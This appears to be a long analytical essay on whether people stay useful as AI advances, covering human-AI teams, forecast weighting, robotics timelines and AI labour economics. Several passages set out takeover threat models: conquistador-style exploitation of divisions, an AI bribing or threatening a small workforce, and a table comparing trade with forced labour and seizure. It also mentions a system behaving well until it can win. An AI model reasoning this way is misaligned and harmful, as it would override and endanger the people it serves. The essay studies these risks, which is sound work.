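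The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The firm coped by relying less on people: the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers later had to undo about the same proportion of changes as before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but wouldn't show whether the code was getting harder to maintain.

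A human bottleneck therefore lasts only as long as people insist on keeping it. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity reflects how developers worked with the tools of 2022 to 2026, and it would rise if companies trusted machines with more of the later steps.

### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

One project had almost none of this loss. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how he used Claude to translate all of Bun's code, more than half a million lines, into another programming language in 11 days. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

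Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year, which would mean one engineer did it in roughly a hundredth of the working time. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the estimate is not independent. But the new version is in use. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found traces of it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on millions of devices.

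The project was unusually well suited to AI. The old program already specified what the new one should do, and around 60,000 automated tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. People had made most of the difficult decisions and written the tests over the previous five years. The tests still missed things, and the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team fixed. Nearly two months after Sumner merged the new code, it was still available to the public only as a preview.

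Sumner says that without AI his team would never have attempted the rewrite. Comparing working hours therefore misses part of the benefit of greater ability, because some projects are worth doing only when they take little effort. The new version fixed 128 faults and stopped a memory leak that could eventually crash some programs. These fixes help users, but the improvement is much less than hundredfold.

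### Whether the cleverest people rule

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objects to the assumption that a system more intelligent than a person would end up with more power than people have. The cleverest people don't run the world, and she thinks humanity's success comes largely from sharing and accumulating discoveries. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day fetching water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean.

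A Swedish study supports the first part. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used tests that men took for military service to compare the chief executives of Swedish companies with the rest of the male population. The median head of a large company was only in the top 17% for cognitive ability, so many thousands of Swedish men scored higher but did not run one.

The usual reply is that differences in ability between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw a scale on which a village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side, with a chimpanzee well below them and plenty of room above. On such a scale, we can learn little about a machine far above both executives and professors by comparing the two groups.

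The conclusion drawn from the Swedish figure depends heavily on extrapolation. The top 17% begins about 0.95 standard deviations above the average. If executives' scores are as spread out as everyone else's, each extra standard deviation multiplies a man's chance of running a large company by about 2.6. That gives somebody slightly cleverer than his colleagues a modest advantage, but over ten standard deviations it would compound to a factor of about 14,000. No person has ever been that far above average, and the advantage might level off long before then. A weak link between intelligence and power among people is compatible with the advantage either compounding or levelling off, so the reply defeats Grace's evidence but provides none for the opposite view.

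Her point about accumulated knowledge is harder to dismiss. Language models learn much of that knowledge from human writing, but this doesn't give them access to the shops, contracts and strangers' cooperation that let an average person order a drink. People would have to give an AI system that access, or it would have to get it by trade, deceit or force.

Grace also points to corporations, which can do far more than any one person and often pursue profit at other people's expense, yet haven't destroyed humanity. Hiring more people doesn't produce a mind that thinks better than the best of them, but this answers Grace only if the danger comes from AI that thinks better than people do. If the danger comes from large numbers of AI systems of roughly human ability, corporations are a fairly good comparison, and the important difference is that they are staffed by people, who can refuse to take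 part.

### The conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, argues from history that even a modest advantage can be enough to defeat a much larger society. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he describes three small European forces that did so within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

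Historians attribute much of the Spanish victories to other causes. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises disease and divisions among the native peoples, along with steel weapons. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor. When Cortés came back, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between two Inca brothers.

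The two explanations damage Kokotajlo's argument to different degrees. Smallpox was luck, which an AI system couldn't count on, though a very capable one might be able to create a disease. Finding allies took skill, since Cortés had to learn who hated the Aztecs and use them. An AI system could look for similar divisions today, and there are many. But the Tlaxcalans also used Cortés to defeat their enemy, and without them his few hundred men would have had little hope of taking the Aztec capital.

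Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's best case because Asia had long shared most of Europe's diseases, so disease is unlikely to explain his victories. The Portuguese had better ships and guns than most of the fleets they met. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese succeeded largely because Asia's great empires cared about land and left the sea to others. The Portuguese took ports and taxed trade, but they didn't conquer India or China, and Chinese fleets beat them in the 1520s.

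All three men are also famous because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez had similar weapons and led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have reached Mexico. A fair estimate of how much the Europeans' advantages helped would have to include expeditions like his.

The conquistadors were no more intelligent than the people they defeated, but they had steel, horses, ocean-going ships and experience of earlier conquests, which Europeans had accumulated over centuries. The comparison with AI therefore fits a system that has already used its ability to develop better technology, but it provides little evidence of how quickly a system could do so.

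## Whether human judgement would stop adding anything

A system can be far better than people at a task and still make mistakes that they can foresee. KataGo beats professionals at ordinary Go, but a player who has learned the ring trick could watch its games and point out when one of its groups was in danger. Human judgement stops adding anything only when nobody can foresee such mistakes, and a system may beat every person long before then.

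### Efficiency relative to humans

A system meets the efficiency condition if nobody can predictably improve on its estimates or plans. Yudkowsky explains this condition in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, mainly by comparison with the stock market. If a share costs $100 today and any careful investor can see that it will cost $110 next month, investors will buy it now and push the price up until the easy profit is gone. Anyone who could keep earning 10% a month from public information would turn $1,000 into about $93 million in ten years, so we rightly doubt people who claim they can.

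The price can still be badly wrong. If the share falls to $60 next month, $100 will have been far too much to pay for it, even though nobody could have predicted the fall. In symbols, if *X* is the true value, *A* is the system's estimate and *H* is everything people know, the estimate is efficient when

$$E[X - A \mid H] = 0$$

The expected error is zero given everything people know, though any single error may be large. Efficiency always depends on who is judging. A share price may be efficient relative to an ordinary investor but not to a director who has seen the unpublished accounts.

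Yudkowsky applies the same idea to plans. A system's plan is efficient if it satisfies the system's preferences at least as well as any plan people can think of. A modern chess program is roughly efficient relative to an amateur, who should assume that a strange move by the program has a point they have missed. It isn't fully efficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to think, who may occasionally find a better move.

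Companies fail this test, which weakens Grace's comparison between AI and corporations. Outsiders can often see what a company is doing wrong. Yudkowsky observes that share prices often rise when a company sacks its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had long thought was a mistake. The investors had no way to profit from correcting the mistake, so it lasted for years.

One reader of the Arbital entry tried to prove that every superintelligence must be efficient. The reader argued that if people could predict one of its errors, the system could too, because it is better at everything, and would correct the error. The argument is weak because it assumes that the system is better than people at finding its own errors. KataGo was superhuman at Go but couldn't detect a weakness in its own play that people could. Superintelligence could be defined to include this ability, but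 then the argument would assume what it is meant to prove.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that efficiency is rarely the threshold that matters. In his view, when a system becomes smarter than people in every way, it becomes harder for people to do anything useful, but neither the economic value of AI nor the safety problem changes much.

### The human obsolescence test

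A system passes Genewein and colleagues' human obsolescence test if help from a large group of people makes virtually no difference to its performance. The people can use any technology they like, so the test doesn't need a cutoff date such as 2010.

Genewein and colleagues had two reasons for not using this as their definition of superintelligence. It could be much harder to meet than beating tens of thousands of experts, because people might use AI to improve their own abilities and so keep contributing long after AI had surpassed them. They also thought it would encourage people to overlook that, even if nobody could add any thinking to the system's work, people would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

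The test also doesn't separate judgement from labour. Ten thousand people could raise a system's output by taking over some of its routine work, even if they were worse than the system at every part of it. A fair test of judgement would compare the team with a system that had enough extra computing power to do that routine work itself.

Passing the test doesn't prove that people have nothing to offer either, since they may know something useful but apply it badly. In experiments, people who could copy an AI system's answers often do worse than the system alone.

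### When a worse judge still helps

Suppose an AI system and an estate agent both value a house. Neither tends to guess too high or too low. The AI's typical error (the standard deviation of its errors) is *a*, the agent's is *h*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The most accurate weighted average gives the agent a weight of

$$w = \frac{a^2 - r\,a\,h}{a^2 + h^2 - 2\,r\,a\,h}$$

and the AI the rest. *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits this method to the economists Bates and Granger, who published it in 1969.

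If the AI is typically wrong by £10,000, the agent by £20,000, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the agent's weight is 0.14. If the AI estimates £300,000 and the agent £335,000, the best combined estimate is £305,000. This weighted average cuts the error variance by about 9% and the typical error from £10,000 to about £9,560. The table keeps the AI's typical error at 1 and the correlation at 0.2.

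| Human's typical error | Best weight on the human | Fall in error variance | Weight above which the human does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 40% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 9% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worse judge can therefore still help, but only up to a definite point. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show that the best combination of two estimates gives both a positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. With a correlation of 0.2, the person stops helping when their typical error is five times the AI's. Their estimate is then the AI's estimate plus random noise, because the AI has already used everything the person knows. Past that point the best weight for the person is negative, so moving the AI's estimate away from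 theirs would make it slightly more accurate. If the errors were uncorrelated, the person's weight would never reach zero. Someone whose typical error was ten times the AI's would still get about 1% of the weight.

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of university notes, includes a theorem that combining two estimates with the best weights is never less accurate than using the better estimate alone. But somebody has to find those weights, and small mistakes do a lot of harm to accuracy when the right weight is small. An agent who insisted on giving their own estimate and the AI's equal weight would raise the error variance by 45%.

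People usually estimate the weights from past cases. Claeskens and colleagues show that this adds errors, which can cancel the benefit of combining. If the agent is twice as inaccurate as the AI, it takes about a dozen past valuations before the combination can be expected to beat the AI alone. If the agent is four times as inaccurate, it takes nearly 400, and by then the developer may have replaced the AI with a new version. Human judgement may therefore stop being useful well before the point where it would add nothing even with the best possible weights.

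### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess is the usual example of a partnership between people and computers that worked for a while. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult computers. From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments let players use any help they wanted, and two amateurs who were good with chess software won the first big one ahead of grandmasters. People took this as evidence that a person who worked well with machines could beat both stronger players and machines playing alone.

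The advantage was less clear than the story suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with a similar number by programs playing alone in those years. He judged the moves using a later and stronger program, Stockfish 4. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the programs' mistakes. The teams may have agreed with Stockfish more often simply because they often consulted several programs, and Stockfish is likely to choose a move that several other programs recommend.

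According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human in human-computer chess teams usually decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed, and mostly didn't add their own ideas about chess. This stopped being worthwhile once programs became strong enough. Choosing between programs became useful again when very different kinds appeared, but by then another program could do the choosing. In a 2017 tournament open to both human-computer teams and programs playing alone, a program playing alone came first and the best team came third.

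avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, reposted a prediction by Gwern Branwen that no useful partnership between people and machines would last more than ten years, because people would soon be "only a liability". A reader replied that board games, with fixed rules and nothing hidden, say little about other work. Branwen's answer was that the enthusiasts for chess teams had been the first to generalise from them. That is fair to the enthusiasts, but the reader's point also applies to Branwen's own prediction.

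### What experiments with teams have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The teams beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

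One set of experiments in the sample shows how both results can happen. People classified pictures of birds and looked for fake hotel reviews. Both tasks used the same experimental design and an AI system that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer. On a yes-or-no question, a weaker judge's verdict alone is little help. If the errors in the hotel task were independent, the AI would have been right in about 69% of the disagreements, so anyone with no other information should always have sided with it. To improve on the AI, people had to recognise reviews it had got wrong, and they mostly couldn't.

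Few of these experiments used generative AI, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the team did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone. If results follow a bell curve, the average team would do worse than about 64% of the better partner's results.

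The 2026 figure is only a rough guide. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer-reviewed experiments also take time to publish, so many probably used models well behind those of late 2026. Comparing the team with whichever partner scored better alone also slightly favours the single partner, because both scores are noisy. Still, the two studies reached very similar conclusions from almost entirely different experiments.

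In both studies, how people and AI worked together seemed to matter. In the 2024 study, teams that created something, such as a text or picture, did better than teams that chose between fixed options. In the newer experiments, teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of such research, concludes that people have repeatedly made results worse where AI was stronger on checkable decisions, unless someone designed the collaboration to prevent this.

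AI can also help by showing when it is likely to be wrong. In the *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) experiment, every AI system was right 66% of the time, but some were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Participants were more likely to beat both the AI's score and their own unaided score when they worked with one of these systems. This may explain why the 2024 review found no average benefit from displaying an AI system's confidence, since a confidence figure that doesn't track accuracy can't help people judge which answers to trust.

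### Doctors and forecasters

Some of the most careful tests come from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases and randomly gave half of them access to GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, though the researchers had written its instructions carefully and the doctors had no training in how to use it. A second trial, published in 2025, tested 92 doctors on how to treat patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points, but doctors using it did no better than GPT-4 alone.

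Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what doctors must do to improve on an AI system. They assume that when the doctor and the AI agree, their shared answer is final. The pair is then more accurate than either alone only if whoever prevails in a disagreement is usually right. Doctors who overrule the AI must therefore correct its errors more often than they reject its correct answers. The researchers checked this against seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column below comes from their counts.

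| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | How often doctors were right when they overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Intestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |

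Doctors and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven tasks, and in each of those three the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. The X-ray result is the most impressive but comes from only seven doctors. The researchers simulated the AI's answers in five tasks, including all four in which the combination did not do better than either alone.

Campagner and colleagues blame the failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages doctors from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that doctors overruled the AI too often. Across the four failures combined, doctors who were wrong when the AI was right kept their wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Doctors who were right when the AI was wrong gave up their answer only about one time in seven.

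Forecasting suits teams better, because a computer can average probabilities without anyone having to persuade anyone else. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues showed two language models the median forecast of a human crowd. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues found that an AI assistant made the forecasts of nearly a thousand people roughly a quarter more accurate. Accuracy improved by a similar amount even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident.

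Those models were much weaker than the ones that matched professional forecasters in 2026. Metaculus's contest kept the two teams separate, but results this close suggest that combining their forecasts would help. If two forecasters have the same typical error, the best combination weights them equally, which reduces the error variance by a fraction (1 − *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is 5%. The benefit would be hard to see in the contest's scores, because chance hides most differences in skill. If the programs keep improving and learn to use everything the professionals use, the best weight on the professionals' forecasts will shrink towards zero.

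### Learning from a better player

People can improve as machines do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, found ideas that people hadn't. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach some of these ideas to grandmasters.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" describes a search inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that distinguished the line of play it chose from a worse alternative. The researchers tested whether each pattern could be taught by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checking whether it then chose better moves in new ones. They discarded patterns that were already common in human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried again with new positions. All four did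 better the second time.

Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. In a larger study of Go, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a modern program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They report that the quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after programs overtook people. Players also began to make more moves nobody had tried before. This fits Deutsch's view that people can understand a better player's ideas once somebody finds a way to explain them.

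But people who learn from a machine may end up adding less to its estimates. Suppose training reduces the estate agent's typical error from 2 to 1.5, but the agent now thinks so much like the AI that the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The agent is more accurate than before, yet the best weight on their estimate has fallen from 0.14 to slightly below zero. A person who wants to catch a system's mistakes needs a source of knowledge that the system lacks, such as a visit to the house.

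Relying on AI can also weaken the skills people need to check it. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found a growth that could turn into cancer in 28.4% of them before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

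### Advice that nobody can check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. The proof checker Lean can confirm a proof that no person understands, and a locksmith's customer can tell whether the door opens. In cases like these, people can catch a system's mistakes even if they are far less able than it is. Most advice on important matters is harder to check. A government that follows a system's economic plan will never find out what would have happened under the alternatives, and may not know for ten years whether the plan worked.

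People could instead rely on the system's record, but a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If 300 recommendations in a row turn out well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. That may be acceptable for valuing houses but not for starting wars, and no government has 300 comparable wars from which to build such a record. A good record is even less useful if the system has its own aims and, as Karnofsky fears, behaves well until it sees a chance of winning.

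Asking for an explanation helps only if the listener can tell a good one from a bad one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. An explanation may still show a doctor where to look, and in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI systems that gave explanations. But if the doctor can't check what the system points to, a fluent explanation may only increase their trust in the system.

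A second AI system could check the first, as some of Google DeepMind's agents did when others cheated. The same weighting formula applies, with the second system in the human's place. Two systems trained on much the same data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. People may then contribute most by choosing systems with different weaknesses to do the checking, although in chess a program eventually took over a similar job.

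### Judgement about ends

Yudkowsky defines an efficient plan by the system's own preferences, so people may not want a plan even when they can't improve it by that standard. So far this section has covered judgement about facts and means, such as what a house is worth, what illness a patient has, or which move wins. People also judge ends, meaning what is worth having and what they would give up for it.

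Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to build flats or a park on an empty site. The system may forecast costs, rents and traffic so well that the planners have nothing to add. It may even predict how the residents would vote. But the prediction couldn't replace the vote, any more than an accurate opinion poll could replace an election, because the vote gets its authority from the residents' right to decide.

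Genewein and colleagues had this kind of role in mind when they said people would still be needed to get worthwhile results from a superintelligence. A system that serves people has to know what they want. The role would be limited, however, because people would choose the goals but couldn't improve how the system achieves them.

Ends and means are also hard to separate. A hospital that wants shorter waiting times could hire more nurses, send patients home sooner or turn away the most difficult cases. The directors may not realise how strongly they object to turning patients away until a system suggests it. A system that served them well would therefore have to keep consulting them, since one instruction at the start couldn't cover every trade-off.

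Some questions about what people want are factual, and AI could become better than people at answering them too. A system with records of thousands of house sales might predict more accurately than a buyer how much they will hate a long commute. The buyer could accept the prediction and still take the house to be near a sick parent. The system would have corrected a mistake about the buyer's future feelings without showing that their priorities were wrong.

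A system that pursued its own goals wouldn't need anyone to approve them. It might study what people want in order to bargain with or deceive them, but it would treat their wishes only as facts about the world. If it were also efficient, human judgement would add nothing to its plans, although the system might still need human labour.

Approval means less when the system has shaped it. AI already changes people's stated views on policy more than elite debaters can, though most of the effect fades within months. If a system talked to every resident in the week before the vote on the park, the effect might only have to last until the vote.

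## Whether a superintelligent system would still need people

An AI system whose plans nobody could improve might still need people to repair its power lines. It might also gain by trading with them, or care what happens to them. One of these reasons can fail while another holds. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their book. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over most of their work. Some of the remaining horses were still useful, and others belonged to people who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think people couldn't stay useful to a superintelligence, so their survival would depend on whether it cared about them.

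### The work behind the machines

AI currently depends on human labour at every stage. Miners dig up the quartz needed to make chips, and factory staff etch the chips with machines that have around 100,000 parts each. Builders put up data centres, and engineers keep power stations running.

The machines also break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faults in the chips and their memory occurred at a rate of about 9 per 100 chips a year. If all those faults were permanent and nobody replaced anything, half the chips would be gone in a little over seven years, though the electricity would fail long before then.

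In January 2026 Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a clearer milestone than AGI. She means a population of AI systems, together with its chips, factories, power stations and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on. At first they could add copies by making their software more efficient, but after that they would need new mines, factories and power stations. To grow for long they would also need new science to cope with shortages of some materials and their own pollution.

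Cotra's milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A system might know how to maintain a power station but be unable to do it if the station had no robots. She expects this gap to close quickly, because AI companies and their suppliers would profit from automating their own work. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

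### How fast robots could replace workers

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thinks self-sufficient AI will take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that robots' bodies are still much worse than ours. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heals when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying. Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that poor control software probably limits them more than poor hands do. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

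Lee expects that even with a good prototype, producing the 100 million to a billion robots he thinks necessary would take 10 to 20 years. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. If output tripled every year, reaching 100 million would take about nine years. Poor durability would delay this only a little, because with yearly doubling, about half of all the robots ever made come from the latest year. If each robot lasted only a year, factories would need one more year to have 100 million working at once, though the cost would be enormous.

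Yearly doubling may be realistic once robots build robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), estimate that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year. They think much smaller machines might eventually reproduce in days or weeks. Cotra also thinks a very capable system might skip humanoid robots and develop something closer to bacteria. Lee thinks developing such machines could take decades of research.

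Lee also doubts that AI systems would have enough knowledge. He thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks, because much of what the staff know isn't written down. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this work by then because it is profitable, and that better systems will learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Her first answer is convincing for chip factories but less so for their thousands of obscure suppliers, where automation would be less profitable. For those suppliers, her argument depends on robots being able to learn almost any job.

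Whether AI is fully self-sufficient may matter less than how many people it still needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. If that number fell to a few thousand, a system could rely on a small group that it bribed or threatened. Lee doubts the number will fall that low before robots can do everything, because the last 1% of the work is spread all over the world. For example, someone has to fix a jammed machine at a mine in Chile, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole. But he agrees that a decade or more before full automation, AI might be able to run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions.

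AI systems' dependence on human labour would give people limited protection. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for essential physical work. The systems would have a reason to keep those workers alive, but not to let them decide anything. Even if the systems needed fifty million workers, that would be less than 1% of humanity.

### Gains from trade

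A system that could survive without people might still do better by trading with them. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 units of good A or 50 units of good B, and a person can make one unit of either. The system is far better at both, but in the time it takes to make one B, it could have made two A. The person gives up only one A to make a B. If the system trades 1.5 A for the person's B, the person ends the hour with 1.5 A instead of 1, and the system saves half an A. Both gain at any rate between 1 and 2 A per B.

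The economics writer Noah Smith uses the principle of comparative advantage, which economists usually credit to David Ricardo, to argue that the vast majority of people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an essay that disputes his conclusion, quotes him calling this "possible — perhaps even likely". Smith's argument depends on computing power being scarce, so that a system doing one job has to leave another undone.

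If computing power becomes plentiful, the gain from hiring a person can disappear. Suppose the system becomes a hundred times faster at making both goods. It still gives up two A to make one B, so an hour of the person's work is worth up to two A. But the system can now make two A in 0.72 seconds. If it spends a second explaining the job or checking the result, it loses by hiring the person.

### What bounds wages

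Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to a whole economy if AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. In his model, an hour of work is worth the computing power it saves. The highest possible wage is

$$W = A\,q$$

where *q* is the computing power needed to do the person's work and *A* is the amount of goods that one unit of computing power can produce. Cheaper computing doesn't push this wage to zero, because the goods that computers make become cheaper too.

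If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, the cap could be anywhere from $20 to $2,000 an hour. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup>, so replacing one person might take between ten and a thousand chips. These figures assume software as efficient as a brain and leave out the cost of a robot body.

Wages would nevertheless become a tiny share of income. At the higher estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a second. If the world's computers reached 10<sup>30</sup>, workers would earn less than 1% of income, and the owners of computers would receive nearly all the rest. Imas and colleagues similarly find that workers lose the extra pay they get for rare skills once companies can copy AI with the same skills.

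Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as live performance, which doesn't. In his account, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. People may be the only ones doing some supplementary work, but only where they earn less than it would cost to replace them with AI.

Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would not keep any essential job entirely human, because the human workforce stays the same size while the AI economy keeps growing. If only people made B, the supply of B would soon limit the growth of the rest of the economy, so AI has to make both goods. In the earlier example, the price of a B would then settle at two A, the amount the machines give up to make one. The person would earn a good wage because they would get the whole gain from trade, but the AI economy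 would gain almost nothing from their work. Restrepo remarks that "we would not be missed" in his AGI economy, whereas today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

He also argues that total wages would be higher than in a world without AGI. A group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so employers would have to offer them at least as much. He acknowledges that the argument fails if other inputs are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He thinks AGI would help increase the supply of both.

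Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), three economists who reviewed Restrepo's paper, are less confident. In *Discussion*, they point out that minerals, space and energy might remain scarce. Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no automation, so it doesn't show that workers would be better off than they are now. And the owners of AI might become so powerful that they no longer had to pay workers what their work was worth. The reviewers expect the change to be slow, because many tasks that AI could do would still cost far more to automate than to leave to people.

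### When taking pays better than trading

A wage has to cover what it costs to stay alive. Suppose the land and energy that support a person for an hour could instead run machines that make three units of some good, while the person's work in that hour is worth at most two. The person then can't earn enough to rent the land and energy they need. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the general point that trade sets a price for labour but doesn't guarantee that anybody can live on it. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, a more optimistic post on the same forum, concedes this but argues that people who own AI would spend their new wealth on things other people can make. In that case people would live well because of what they owned rather than because machines needed them.

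If nothing protects people's property, the system can also weigh force against trade. The table shows what the system gains from each hour of a person's time, compared with leaving the person alone. The table leaves out anything the system would lose in fighting.

| What the system does | Gain per hour |
|---|---|
| Buys one B for 1.5 A | 0.5 A |
| Forces the person to make one B for nothing | 2 A |
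| Takes the land and energy for its machines | 3 A |

Taking the land yields 2.5 A an hour more than trading. If the land could produce only 0.4 A, trading would yield more than taking it, but forced labour would still yield more than either. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain more by trading than by ignoring each other. It doesn't cover the case where one can rob or enslave the other, as commenters on *Why Comparative Advantage Does Not Help Horses* also point out.

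Enforceable property rights change the result because the system would lose more in penalties than it would gain by theft. The losses from conflict can also protect people without any law. Suppose the system would lose 100,000 A per person in damage and defence by taking the land. At 2.5 A an hour, it would recover that loss in 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years. A system that expects to exist for centuries might consider that worthwhile.

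North American history includes both trade and seizure. For two centuries, European traders bought furs from native hunters, who could get them more cheaply. Settlers who wanted farmland had less reason to trade. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in "Raid or Trade?" (1994) that fighting also became more common once the United States had a permanent army, because settlers no longer had to do the fighting themselves.

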